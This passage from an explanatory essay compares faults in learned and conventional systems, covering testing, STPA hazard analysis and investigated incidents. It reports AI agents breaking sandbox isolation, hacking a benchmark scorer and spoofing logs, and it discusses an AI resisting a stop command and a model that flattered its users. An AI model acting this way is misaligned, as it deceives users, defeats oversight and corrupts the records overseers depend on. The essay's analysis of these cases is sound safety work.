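The demands also have to be independent. Kästner gives the example of a medical dataset with several scans from each patient. A tester learns less from several scans of one patient than from the same number of scans of different patients. Likewise, 10,000 video frames might show only 100 pedestrians, with 100 nearly identical frames of each. In the worst case, the tester has 100 independent demands and an upper bound of about 0.03. Kästner also warns against testing a model repeatedly on the same data and adjusting it in between, because later results become too optimistic.

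Salay and colleagues note that the error rate over a finite number of inputs can differ from the true rate. A particular user therefore can't know what to expect, even given a correct probability. If the true probability of failure is 0.0003 per demand, about 4% of users would see two or more failures in their first 1,000 demands, at least six times the expected rate.

On this evidence, learned systems and ordinary programs are alike in that testers can estimate how often either will fail, using the same formula with the same caveats. But the method works because it needs no information about causes. It therefore gives a failure rate for the component, not a list of faults to inject.

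### Finding the mistake and checking the repair

The two kinds of system differ more when somebody has to fix a wrong answer. A programmer can trace the date program's mistake to the rule for the length of February, fix the rule, and check the new version against the calendar. The braking detector has no such rule, and any repair may cause new mistakes, so its developers have to test it again on everything else.

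Kästner explains the difference by distinguishing verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the program meets the customer's needs. If the customer needed dates in the Hebrew calendar, a program that handles the ordinary calendar correctly would pass verification but fail validation. A single wrong date counts as a bug in a program, even if the developers decide not to fix it, but a single wrong prediction is not normally a reason to reject a learned model.

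Kästner compares machine learning to requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system should do, rather than to writing code. Requirements engineers infer a specification from interviews, and a learning algorithm infers rules from data. The trained model can then count as the specification, and the code that runs it is generated almost automatically. On this view, a model should be judged by whether it fits the problem, so Kästner recommends avoiding the term "model bug" and discussing a model's fit or accuracy instead.

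The comparison doesn't show that a network has no fault, because mistakes in specifications are faults too. An ambiguous phrase in a requirement made the reactor overheat, but its engineers could find the phrase by rereading the requirement. Kästner acknowledges that most learned models are hard to interpret, which makes them harder to validate than an ordinary specification. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) says that requirements engineering still needs a systematic process for modelling the requirements of learned systems.

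Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to measure what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply when engineers lack a specification or cannot read the implementation. They counted highly recommended methods twice as much as recommended ones and averaged the results over the standard's four risk levels.

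| What engineers have | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| A readable implementation but no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification but no readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

An unreadable implementation hardly affects testing, because most tests only examine outputs, but it severely limits verification, because methods such as inspections and walkthroughs require somebody to follow the logic. A network that recognises pedestrians usually has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation, so its developers probably lose more methods than either row suggests. The percentages describe the loss of methods designed for programs, so they don't measure a corresponding loss of safety. Salay and Czarnecki say that programs have an "error rate" too, because they contain bugs.

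Kästner says that ordinary programs rarely have comprehensive, formal specifications in practice, and Communications of the ACM's *What Is a ‘Bug’?* observes that most bugs "are not so clear cut" as an outright crash.

Conversely, developers can write partial specifications for learned models. Salay and colleagues suggest using the fact that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall to filter out false detections. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon course, gives the example of a credit rating that should not change when only the applicant's gender changes. A tester can check this without knowing the correct rating.

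Each such rule covers only part of correct behavior. For example, a rule might require the braking detector to respond the same way to a picture and its mirror image, but a detector that missed the person with the bicycle in both pictures would pass.

Shaw accepts that specifications are usually incomplete but thinks that large language models, which learn to predict text, have a statistical basis "of a different kind" from the uncertainty in older systems. That uncertainty might come from physical components or variations in the input. Shaw argues that the statistical basis of machine learning does not allow rigorous reasoning about the results.

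Someone who has read the date program's rules can be confident about 2 March 2031 without testing that date, because the same rule covers every day in March. Testers normally can't extend the detector's result on one street scene to another in this way. The formula for failure probability applies to both systems, but confidence in the detector depends on it much more, because the date program has several other sources of evidence.

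### How much of the difficulty comes from the open world?

Date programs are unusually easy to specify, so comparing one with a braking detector may exaggerate the effect of learning. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of the difficulty of making automated vehicles safe comes from the open world, where vehicles meet situations their developers did not foresee. A driving system made entirely of hand-written rules would have the same problem.

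A hypothetical car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car's specification does not mention hidden areas that might contain people, so the car keeps going too fast to stop in time. Safety engineers call the car's inability to allow for hidden pedestrians a functional insufficiency. The collision would happen whether a programmer had written the car's driving rules or a network had learned them.

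The remedy also begins the same way for both kinds of system. Developers add hidden areas to the specification and require the car to respond to people who may emerge from them. How the system was built matters only after that. For example, if a network handles perception, the new requirement might mean including labelled hidden areas in the training data.

Nolte and colleagues use this argument to answer the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee, or V-model, is the usual plan for safety-critical development. Engineers refine requirements into a design and then into code, and check the result at each stage. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open world also breaks the Vee, because it leaves the original requirements incomplete.

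They still attribute several problems to AI itself. A model may have up to trillions of interacting parameters, so engineers can't understand how it works without special methods. A slight change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Developers also have to show that their datasets have suitable labels and cover enough of the possible inputs, a task with no direct equivalent in hand-written software.

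The parked-vehicle example shows that the two sources of difficulty overlap, but not how large each one is, and it suits the argument particularly well. AlexNet also labelled an altered photograph of a school bus an ostrich, and that error is harder to blame on the open world because any sensible specification would include school buses.

A network trained to calculate dates would have only one of the two difficulties. The calendar provides a complete specification, so a tester could check all 1,461 dates in a four-year period and find every mistake, but the developers still couldn't point to a faulty rule for February and correct it. With a hand-written driving program, people could read and correct the rules, but nobody could list every situation it might face. The braking detector has both difficulties. Replacing it with hand-written rules would make its mistakes easier to trace, but the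 developers could still have forgotten to include bicycles.

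## What does systems-theoretic safety analysis use instead of faults?

Some safety engineers begin by deciding which outcomes a system must never cause, rather than by listing faults. They then work backwards to find out how the system might cause those outcomes. One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed since 2004. It has attracted AI researchers because it covers accidents in which every part works as specified.

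### Reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson argues that engineers often confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that always meets its production targets while leaking toxic gas is reliable but unsafe. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is dangerous in that situation.

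Improving either reliability or safety can worsen the other. A stronger tank bursts less often, but the pressure is higher when it does burst, so the damage may be greater. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. If so, a system could pass a fault injection campaign with 100% coverage and still cause accidents when no component fails.

Leveson calls this kind of accident a component interaction accident. Every part meets its own requirements, and the harm comes from how the parts work together, so making the parts more reliable doesn't prevent it.

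### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

A standard example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. These sensors also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

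The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) suggests that the omission occurred because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. But its developers started it early to spread out the processor's work. The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The legs behaved normally, and the software did what its requirements specified. A backup computer running the same software would have shut down the engines too.

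Leveson's claim that no component failed depends on judging each component by its own requirements. Avižienis and colleagues would say the specification contained a fault. Both explanations point to the same missing requirement, so the disagreement is partly about words. But the starting point affects what an engineer checks. An engineer who lists the ways a leg sensor can break may never consider what a healthy sensor does while the legs unfold, whereas one who starts from "the engines stop too early" has to consider every reason the software might stop them.

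### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a program, a pilot or a government regulator, acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its actions using a process model, its representation of the current state of the process. A thermostat's process model may be a single temperature, while a pilot's includes the aircraft's position, speed and settings.

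The controller has to enforce safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. In STAMP, accidents happen when the system does not enforce these constraints adequately, often because a controller's process model doesn't match reality. On Mars Polar Lander, the constraint was that the engines had to run until the spacecraft landed. According to the software's process model, the spacecraft had already landed, and shutting down the engines would have been correct if that had been true.

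In STAMP, a broken part is still one of many possible reasons for losing control. The analysis also covers the people and organisations above the machine. Engineers who write and review requirements count as controllers, so an investigator can ask what feedback would have alerted them to the false signals.

### Four steps with a learned controller

The invented braking detector shows how STPA works. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres.

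Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is an injury to a pedestrian, and the hazard is that the moving car gets closer to a person ahead than its stopping distance. Analysts then restate the hazard as a safety constraint, which is that the car must not get that close. Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning individual components at this stage, because this makes less obvious causes easier to overlook.

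The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The detector commands the brakes and receives feedback from camera software in the form of scores for shape and motion. A driver supervises the detector and can also brake.

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions by considering four ways in which each action could lead to a hazard.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the braking detector |
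|---|---|
| Not providing the action | It does not brake when a person is 14 metres ahead |
| Providing the action | It brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | A person comes into view 28 metres ahead, and it brakes more than one second later |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It releases the brakes after one second, with the car still moving towards the person at 7 metres per second |

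Braking in front of a lorry does not lead to the hazard identified in the first step, so the analysts would go back and add a hazard for collisions from behind.

The detector's failure to brake for the person pushing a bicycle belongs in the first row. The detector calculated a score of −0.6 and correctly followed its rule for negative scores, which is to do nothing. Doing nothing was unsafe because of the situation on the road. Leveson and Thomas say that the description of an unsafe control action should specify the true situation rather than the controller's estimate of it. Analysts can therefore write the constraint that the detector must brake whenever a person is within stopping distance, without identifying a defective parameter or, at this stage, even thinking of bicycles.

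The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why the car might not carry out a safe one. The detector's computer might lose power, its decision rule might be inadequate, another controller might send it an unsafe command, or its process model might be wrong. Worn brakes might not respond to a correct command. In the scenario for the person with the bicycle, the bicycle lowers the shape score and the detector responds as if the road were clear.

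It is hard to say whether this is a wrong process model or an inadequate decision rule, because the detector's formula determines whether a person is present and whether to brake in a single step. A hand-written controller might do these separately. The analysts can propose a safeguard without deciding which explanation is right, such as a radar that stops the car for any large object in its path, whatever the object looks like. This could also protect a person hidden behind an open umbrella, even if nobody on the team had thought of umbrellas. The radar would sometimes stop the car for harmless objects, so the analysts would have to consider its unsafe control actions too.

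STPA can therefore help protect against wrong outputs whose causes nobody knows. However, it doesn't show how often the detector will satisfy its constraint. Estimating that still requires testing on street scenes, which has all the limits of an accuracy test.

### From constraints to training examples

It is unclear how well STPA suits a component whose developers specify its behaviour through examples. The Mars Polar Lander software needed a requirement to ignore touchdown signals while the legs were unfolding, and a programmer could have written a rule for it. The braking detector's developers can't write the constraint "brake for every person" into the detector as a rule. They can change the training scenes, labels or scoring, but they can't be sure that training will produce a detector that satisfies the constraint.

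*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that also models the development process and the finer workings of the learned component. In the paper's own comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards. DeepSTPA gave more comprehensive results, but was more complex and took longer.

For the braking detector, this approach would treat the developers' choice of training scenes as a control action, and leaving out bicycles as an unsafe control action of the "not provided" type. Avižienis and colleagues would call this omission a development fault, so at this level the two approaches describe nearly the same thing. Under either approach, someone still has to realise that bicycles matter and decide how many scenes with bicycles are enough.

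### No coverage figure

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. A system with 10 control actions therefore gives analysts 40 combinations to consider, and a reviewer can check that they considered them all. But each combination can include any number of situations, so covering all 40 doesn't prove that the analysts thought of every dangerous situation. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee that they will. *Beyond Normal Accidents* makes the more modest claim that hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident even though engineers usually can't predict every scenario.

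STPA has no equivalent of a coverage figure. If analysts find 40 loss scenarios and the developers deal with all of them, they still can't claim 100% coverage, because nobody knows how many scenarios the analysts missed. Fault injection has a similar problem with faults outside its model, but inside the model a tester can count the possible faults, draw a random sample and calculate a confidence interval. Loss scenarios don't form a population that a tester can sample in this way.

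STPA also excludes the likelihood of each scenario by design. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and tell analysts to include unsafe control actions even when a safeguard exists. Analysts can rank scenarios by how serious the loss would be, but they need other evidence to estimate the probability of an accident.

The results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues say in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources. They consider this normal for such methods, which let others inspect the analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for judgement. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck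 and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

People may also mistake a completed analysis for proof that the system is safe. In the slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson makes a similar criticism of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Leveson argues that people can always produce evidence of safety, and that those who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence in its favour. STPA reduces this bias by directing analysts to look for dangers, but a company could still treat the finished document as a safety certificate.

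The slides also describe a team that used STPA to look for ways in which a new US missile defence system might launch by accident. The team found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was operating exactly as intended.

### Does STPA find more than failure-mode analysis?

Leveson and Thomas report that, in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Results from other studies are more mixed.

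The usual alternatives to STPA are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, engineers list how each component might fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and trace the combinations of events that could cause it. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared the three methods by having 21 students use them to identify software safety requirements. The students worked in three groups, and every group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

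| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

The shares in the first column add up to exactly 1, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner added the three lists together and counted a requirement again each time another method found it. If so, the figures show that STPA's lists were about 36% longer than FMEA's and took about 23% longer to produce, not that STPA found 44% of the distinct requirements. The shares of requirement types aren't affected by any such double counting, and STPA's lead over FMEA was smaller there. Neither measure includes requirements that all three methods missed.

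The experiment supports the claim that STPA finds more, but not that it takes less time. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and experts might work faster. Each method's averages also come from only three group sessions.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond, and found similar results. Its version of FMEA included incorrect software behaviour, such as braking unnecessarily. A failure-mode analysis can therefore include wrong outputs from a component that isn't broken, if the engineers define "failure" broadly enough.

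FMEA also produces a number for ranking risks. Sulaman and colleagues scored severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplied the scores to get a number from 1 to 125. For software, the probability score is a judgement, which they based partly on the component's complexity, so the number is less precise than it looks beside a list of scenarios.

### Applications to AI

Advocates of STPA for AI argue that developers need to look for hazards systematically before they can claim that a powerful model is safe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) supports this with a pilot study of service reliability at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study shows that a small team can use STPA on complex software, but it does not show that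 the method works equally well for learned behaviour.

Barrett and colleagues adapt STPA to loss of control, where people can no longer keep an AI system within safe limits. In their basic model, a person is the controller and the AI is part of the process the person has to control.

One of their scenarios concerns a command to stop the AI. The AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. The person's process model is wrong because they assume the AI has the intended goals. Much as with the braking detector, an analyst can describe the danger this way without identifying a defect in the AI's parameters.

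But the description doesn't show whether a particular AI has such a goal. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not attempt to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. They also leave open whether it would apply to systems far more capable than people. Their detailed work covers only a simple control loop during operation, without interactions between AI agents.

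Carlucci and colleagues studied the more specific case of an AI company using a coding agent on its own software. They set aside FMEA and fault trees because those methods trace harm to the failures of individual parts. Their STPA model has three controllers: the company's safety and security staff, its software engineers and the agent itself. One unsafe control action is for the safety staff to shut down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. They might recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue, so they could act too late even if everyone followed the correct procedure.

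They also used FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. For example, engineers who review the agent's code often also read its explanation. Even careful reviewers may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Over time, reviewers may also come to judge the agent's later work by its earlier tests and documentation.

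These dangers are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not observe them inside a company. They built a generic example from public documents and used a language model to suggest many of the scenarios. They warn that using the model may have affected which scenarios they considered. They did not rank the dangers because they had no operational data on how often each might occur.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's critique to AI safety research as a whole. (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance.) They argue that benchmark scores, alignment and robustness to altered inputs are properties of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but can't establish that the whole system is safe. One of their examples is a model for allocating medical care that used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients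 in the United States spent less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this.

The argument is convincing for the medical model, where the harm came from what the developers chose to predict. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject treating AI as a source of risk in itself. That is harder to accept for an AI that resists being stopped, because the safety of the whole system then depends on the AI's goals. Carlucci and colleagues recognise a related limit in FRAM, which assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that changed its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate that assumption, and engineers would need evidence about the agent itself to know whether it was doing so.

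## What do investigated accidents and incidents show?

Three questions apply to any accident, whether or not the system learned its behaviour. Did any part break? Which parts worked as built? Would testing with injected component faults have revealed the problem beforehand? Public agencies and companies have published enough about several incidents involving learned systems to answer these questions, at least in part.

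### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no defect in the brakes, lights or any other major mechanical system. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

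The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The software then classified her to help predict where she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
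| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and usually treated it as stationary. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. To predict from the woman's movement that she would cross, it would have had to keep classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

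By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to act. It then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

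The software followed its design throughout, although its developers didn't want it to keep changing its classification. If the operator counts as part of the system, however, then one part did fail. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds, contrary to Uber's procedures. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation, because people are very poor at monitoring a system that rarely goes wrong, and it criticised Uber for not guarding against this.

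Cutting a sensor's signal would not have exposed the classification problem. But a tester could have simulated a simple component fault, an operator who doesn't respond. That test would have shown that nothing else braked hard when the software recognised a danger too late.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have done so, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

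A tester could also have changed an object's class every second or so and seen the software lose track of the object's movement, without knowing why a classifier might change the class. Fault injection might therefore have found two weaknesses that contributed to the woman's death, though it could not have explained why the classifier was wrong.

The crash also does little to show that the input was impossible to anticipate. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered this, but the software's design did not allow for it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to do so, and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, a later version recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time.

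### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a notice to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. According to the notice, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The notice does not specify whether the mistake was in perception or in the choice of action, which was also unclear for the invented braking detector. It also does not distinguish learned parts of the software from rules that programmers wrote.

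Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled driving systems had the defect, as one would expect of a systematic fault. Regulators can evidently order or accept a recall without anyone finding a broken part.

In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

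KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes two of the events that led California to act. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Effective 11 November, the state barred Waymo from its freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It also issued a second recall, covering 4,488 cars, and had no permanent remedy by the end of the month.

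The later incidents show that Waymo's checks before the cars returned were not enough to establish that the June update worked. They don't prove that the update was useless, because nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly before and after it, so the failure rates can't be compared.

School buses present a similar problem. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the regulator is investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

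Better perception would not prevent every failure of this kind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down, but might not stop. A list of perception faults would omit this failure because the cars detected the danger but responded inadequately. It would include another case, in which a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then blocked the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision.

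Waymo's notice on construction zones does not attribute those incidents to a failed sensor. To reproduce them, testers would have had to put closed lanes in front of a working car, which is an accuracy test, rather than disable a camera or a radar to see whether the car can cope without it. California's restriction didn't depend on finding the cause. In Leveson's terms, the state imposed a safety constraint by keeping the cars away from the hazard.

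### An over-flattering model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI published its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that May.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

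To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. If OpenAI adds the two signals, training favours the flattering answer by 1.5 to 1.3, even though both signals and the program that adjusts the model are working correctly.

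The tests before release also worked, but none of them specifically measured flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which had helped push the model towards flattery.

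A tester might have exposed the problem by asking the model to comment on a foolish business plan, which requires no fault model. Damaging the model's parameters or the computers that ran it would not have exposed it. The incident resembles a component interaction accident, but the interacting components were changes to training, and their combined effect was visible only in the finished model.

### When the machinery does break

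Between August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received noticeably worse answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic attributed the decline to three overlapping bugs. The bugs were in the systems that send requests to servers and turn the models' calculations into text, and nobody had changed the models' parameters.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed work among its servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

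The second was a configuration mistake on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The mistake occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include Thai or Chinese characters.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could produce different results for which token was most probable. As a result, the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had worked around a related problem in December 2024, then removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the cause.

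These were systematic faults, since no chip had worn out, but they fit the ordinary meaning of a fault much better than the flattering update does. Engineers could identify the wrong server, the wrong setting or the faulty operation and correct it without retraining.

Fault injection suits such faults well. A tester could send 1% of requests to the wrong servers, or randomly remove the most probable token, and check whether the monitoring detects the problem. The tester would not need to know about the compiler bug, because Arlat and Crouzet's criterion only requires the injected fault to cause similar errors.

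Such a test would have been useful, because Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to Anthropic, was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on an average. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, and the model's success rate there was 70% instead of 80%, the overall success rate would fall only to 79.92%.

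The user complaints looked much like complaints about a badly trained model. Someone who saw only a worse answer could not have told whether the cause was in the model or in the system around it, so investigators have to check both before concluding that "nothing broke".

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment that should have kept it apart from the others.

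METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated on site for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. In July, The Decoder had reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. But METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which fits with their already having a way to cheat.

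This is a mixed case. The isolation between agents failed, as any safeguard can. The test was also faulty. METR estimated that agents could not exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs through the intended weakness. But an ordinary program in the same sandbox would have kept failing at an impossible task or stopped with an error. The agents used the gap in isolation to pursue a better score, as in reward hacking, and nobody had damaged them to make them do it.

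The agents were plausibly acting as training had made them act, but METR couldn't confirm this. OpenAI had deactivated the model responsible for most of the activity, so METR could not repeat the events with one condition changed. METR concentrated on a single week, 7 to 13 July. Unlike in a normal air-crash investigation, it also had to consider whether the system under investigation had falsified the records. It found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

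Testers could have deliberately opened a forbidden connection between two sandboxes and checked whether anyone noticed. This conventional fault injection, applied to a safeguard, could have revealed weak monitoring before the agents found a connection of their own. But it would have been a poor way to predict what 1,200 agents would do together. Individual agents also behaved differently. One considered joining the activity, described it as malicious in its reasoning, and stayed out.

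### How common are failures without a broken part?

The Waymo incidents and the flattering update are good evidence that a learned system can behave dangerously or badly even when no part is broken. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because a few well-documented incidents are not a random sample. Failures without a broken part may be overrepresented, because a company can replace a dead sensor without telling anyone, while a car that drives into a construction zone attracts reporters. Or they may be underrepresented, because a broken part leaves evidence that an investigator can identify, while a failure with no obvious cause may never be explained.

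Larger collections of incidents often don't show what caused them. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. The NTSB sorted them by who struck whom. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, the test car hit something in 2, and a pedestrian vandalised the car in the other 2. The list doesn't show how often the test car's own behaviour contributed. For example, the car may have braked unexpectedly before some of the 25 crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

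*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) tries to classify causes directly, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. It records each AI system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that may have caused the harm. Outsiders nearly always know the purpose and often know the technology, but they seldom know the cause, so experts have to infer it and record how confident they are. Percentages calculated from these labels would partly reflect the experts' assumptions.

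The most relevant figure comes from early tests of self-driving cars in California. Companies had to report each disengagement, when the automated system gave up control or the driver took over. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents from 2014 to 2017, using software to match the wording of each report to a list of fault types. Learned systems for perception and for decision and control were the primary cause of 64% of the disengagements.

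That suggests broken hardware and ordinary software bugs were not the main problem in those cars, but 64% is not the share of failures in which nothing broke. The companies wrote the descriptions themselves, sometimes in only a few words, and a car reported as failing to recognise something could have had a dirty lens or a bug in the surrounding code. Most disengagements also ended without an accident. The cars are now about ten years old, so the percentage may be very different today.

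Any such figure also depends on how many causes each incident can be assigned. If the Tempe crash could be assigned only one, a researcher would have to choose between the classification, the inattentive operator and the decision to switch off Volvo's braking. That choice would determine whether the crash counted as a failure with a broken part.

Better records might help establish what share of failures involve no broken part. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including how training and deployment led to the behaviour. To measure the share, companies would also have to record failures like Anthropic's server bugs and classify both kinds by the same rules.

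## How do safety standards describe a failure in which nothing broke?

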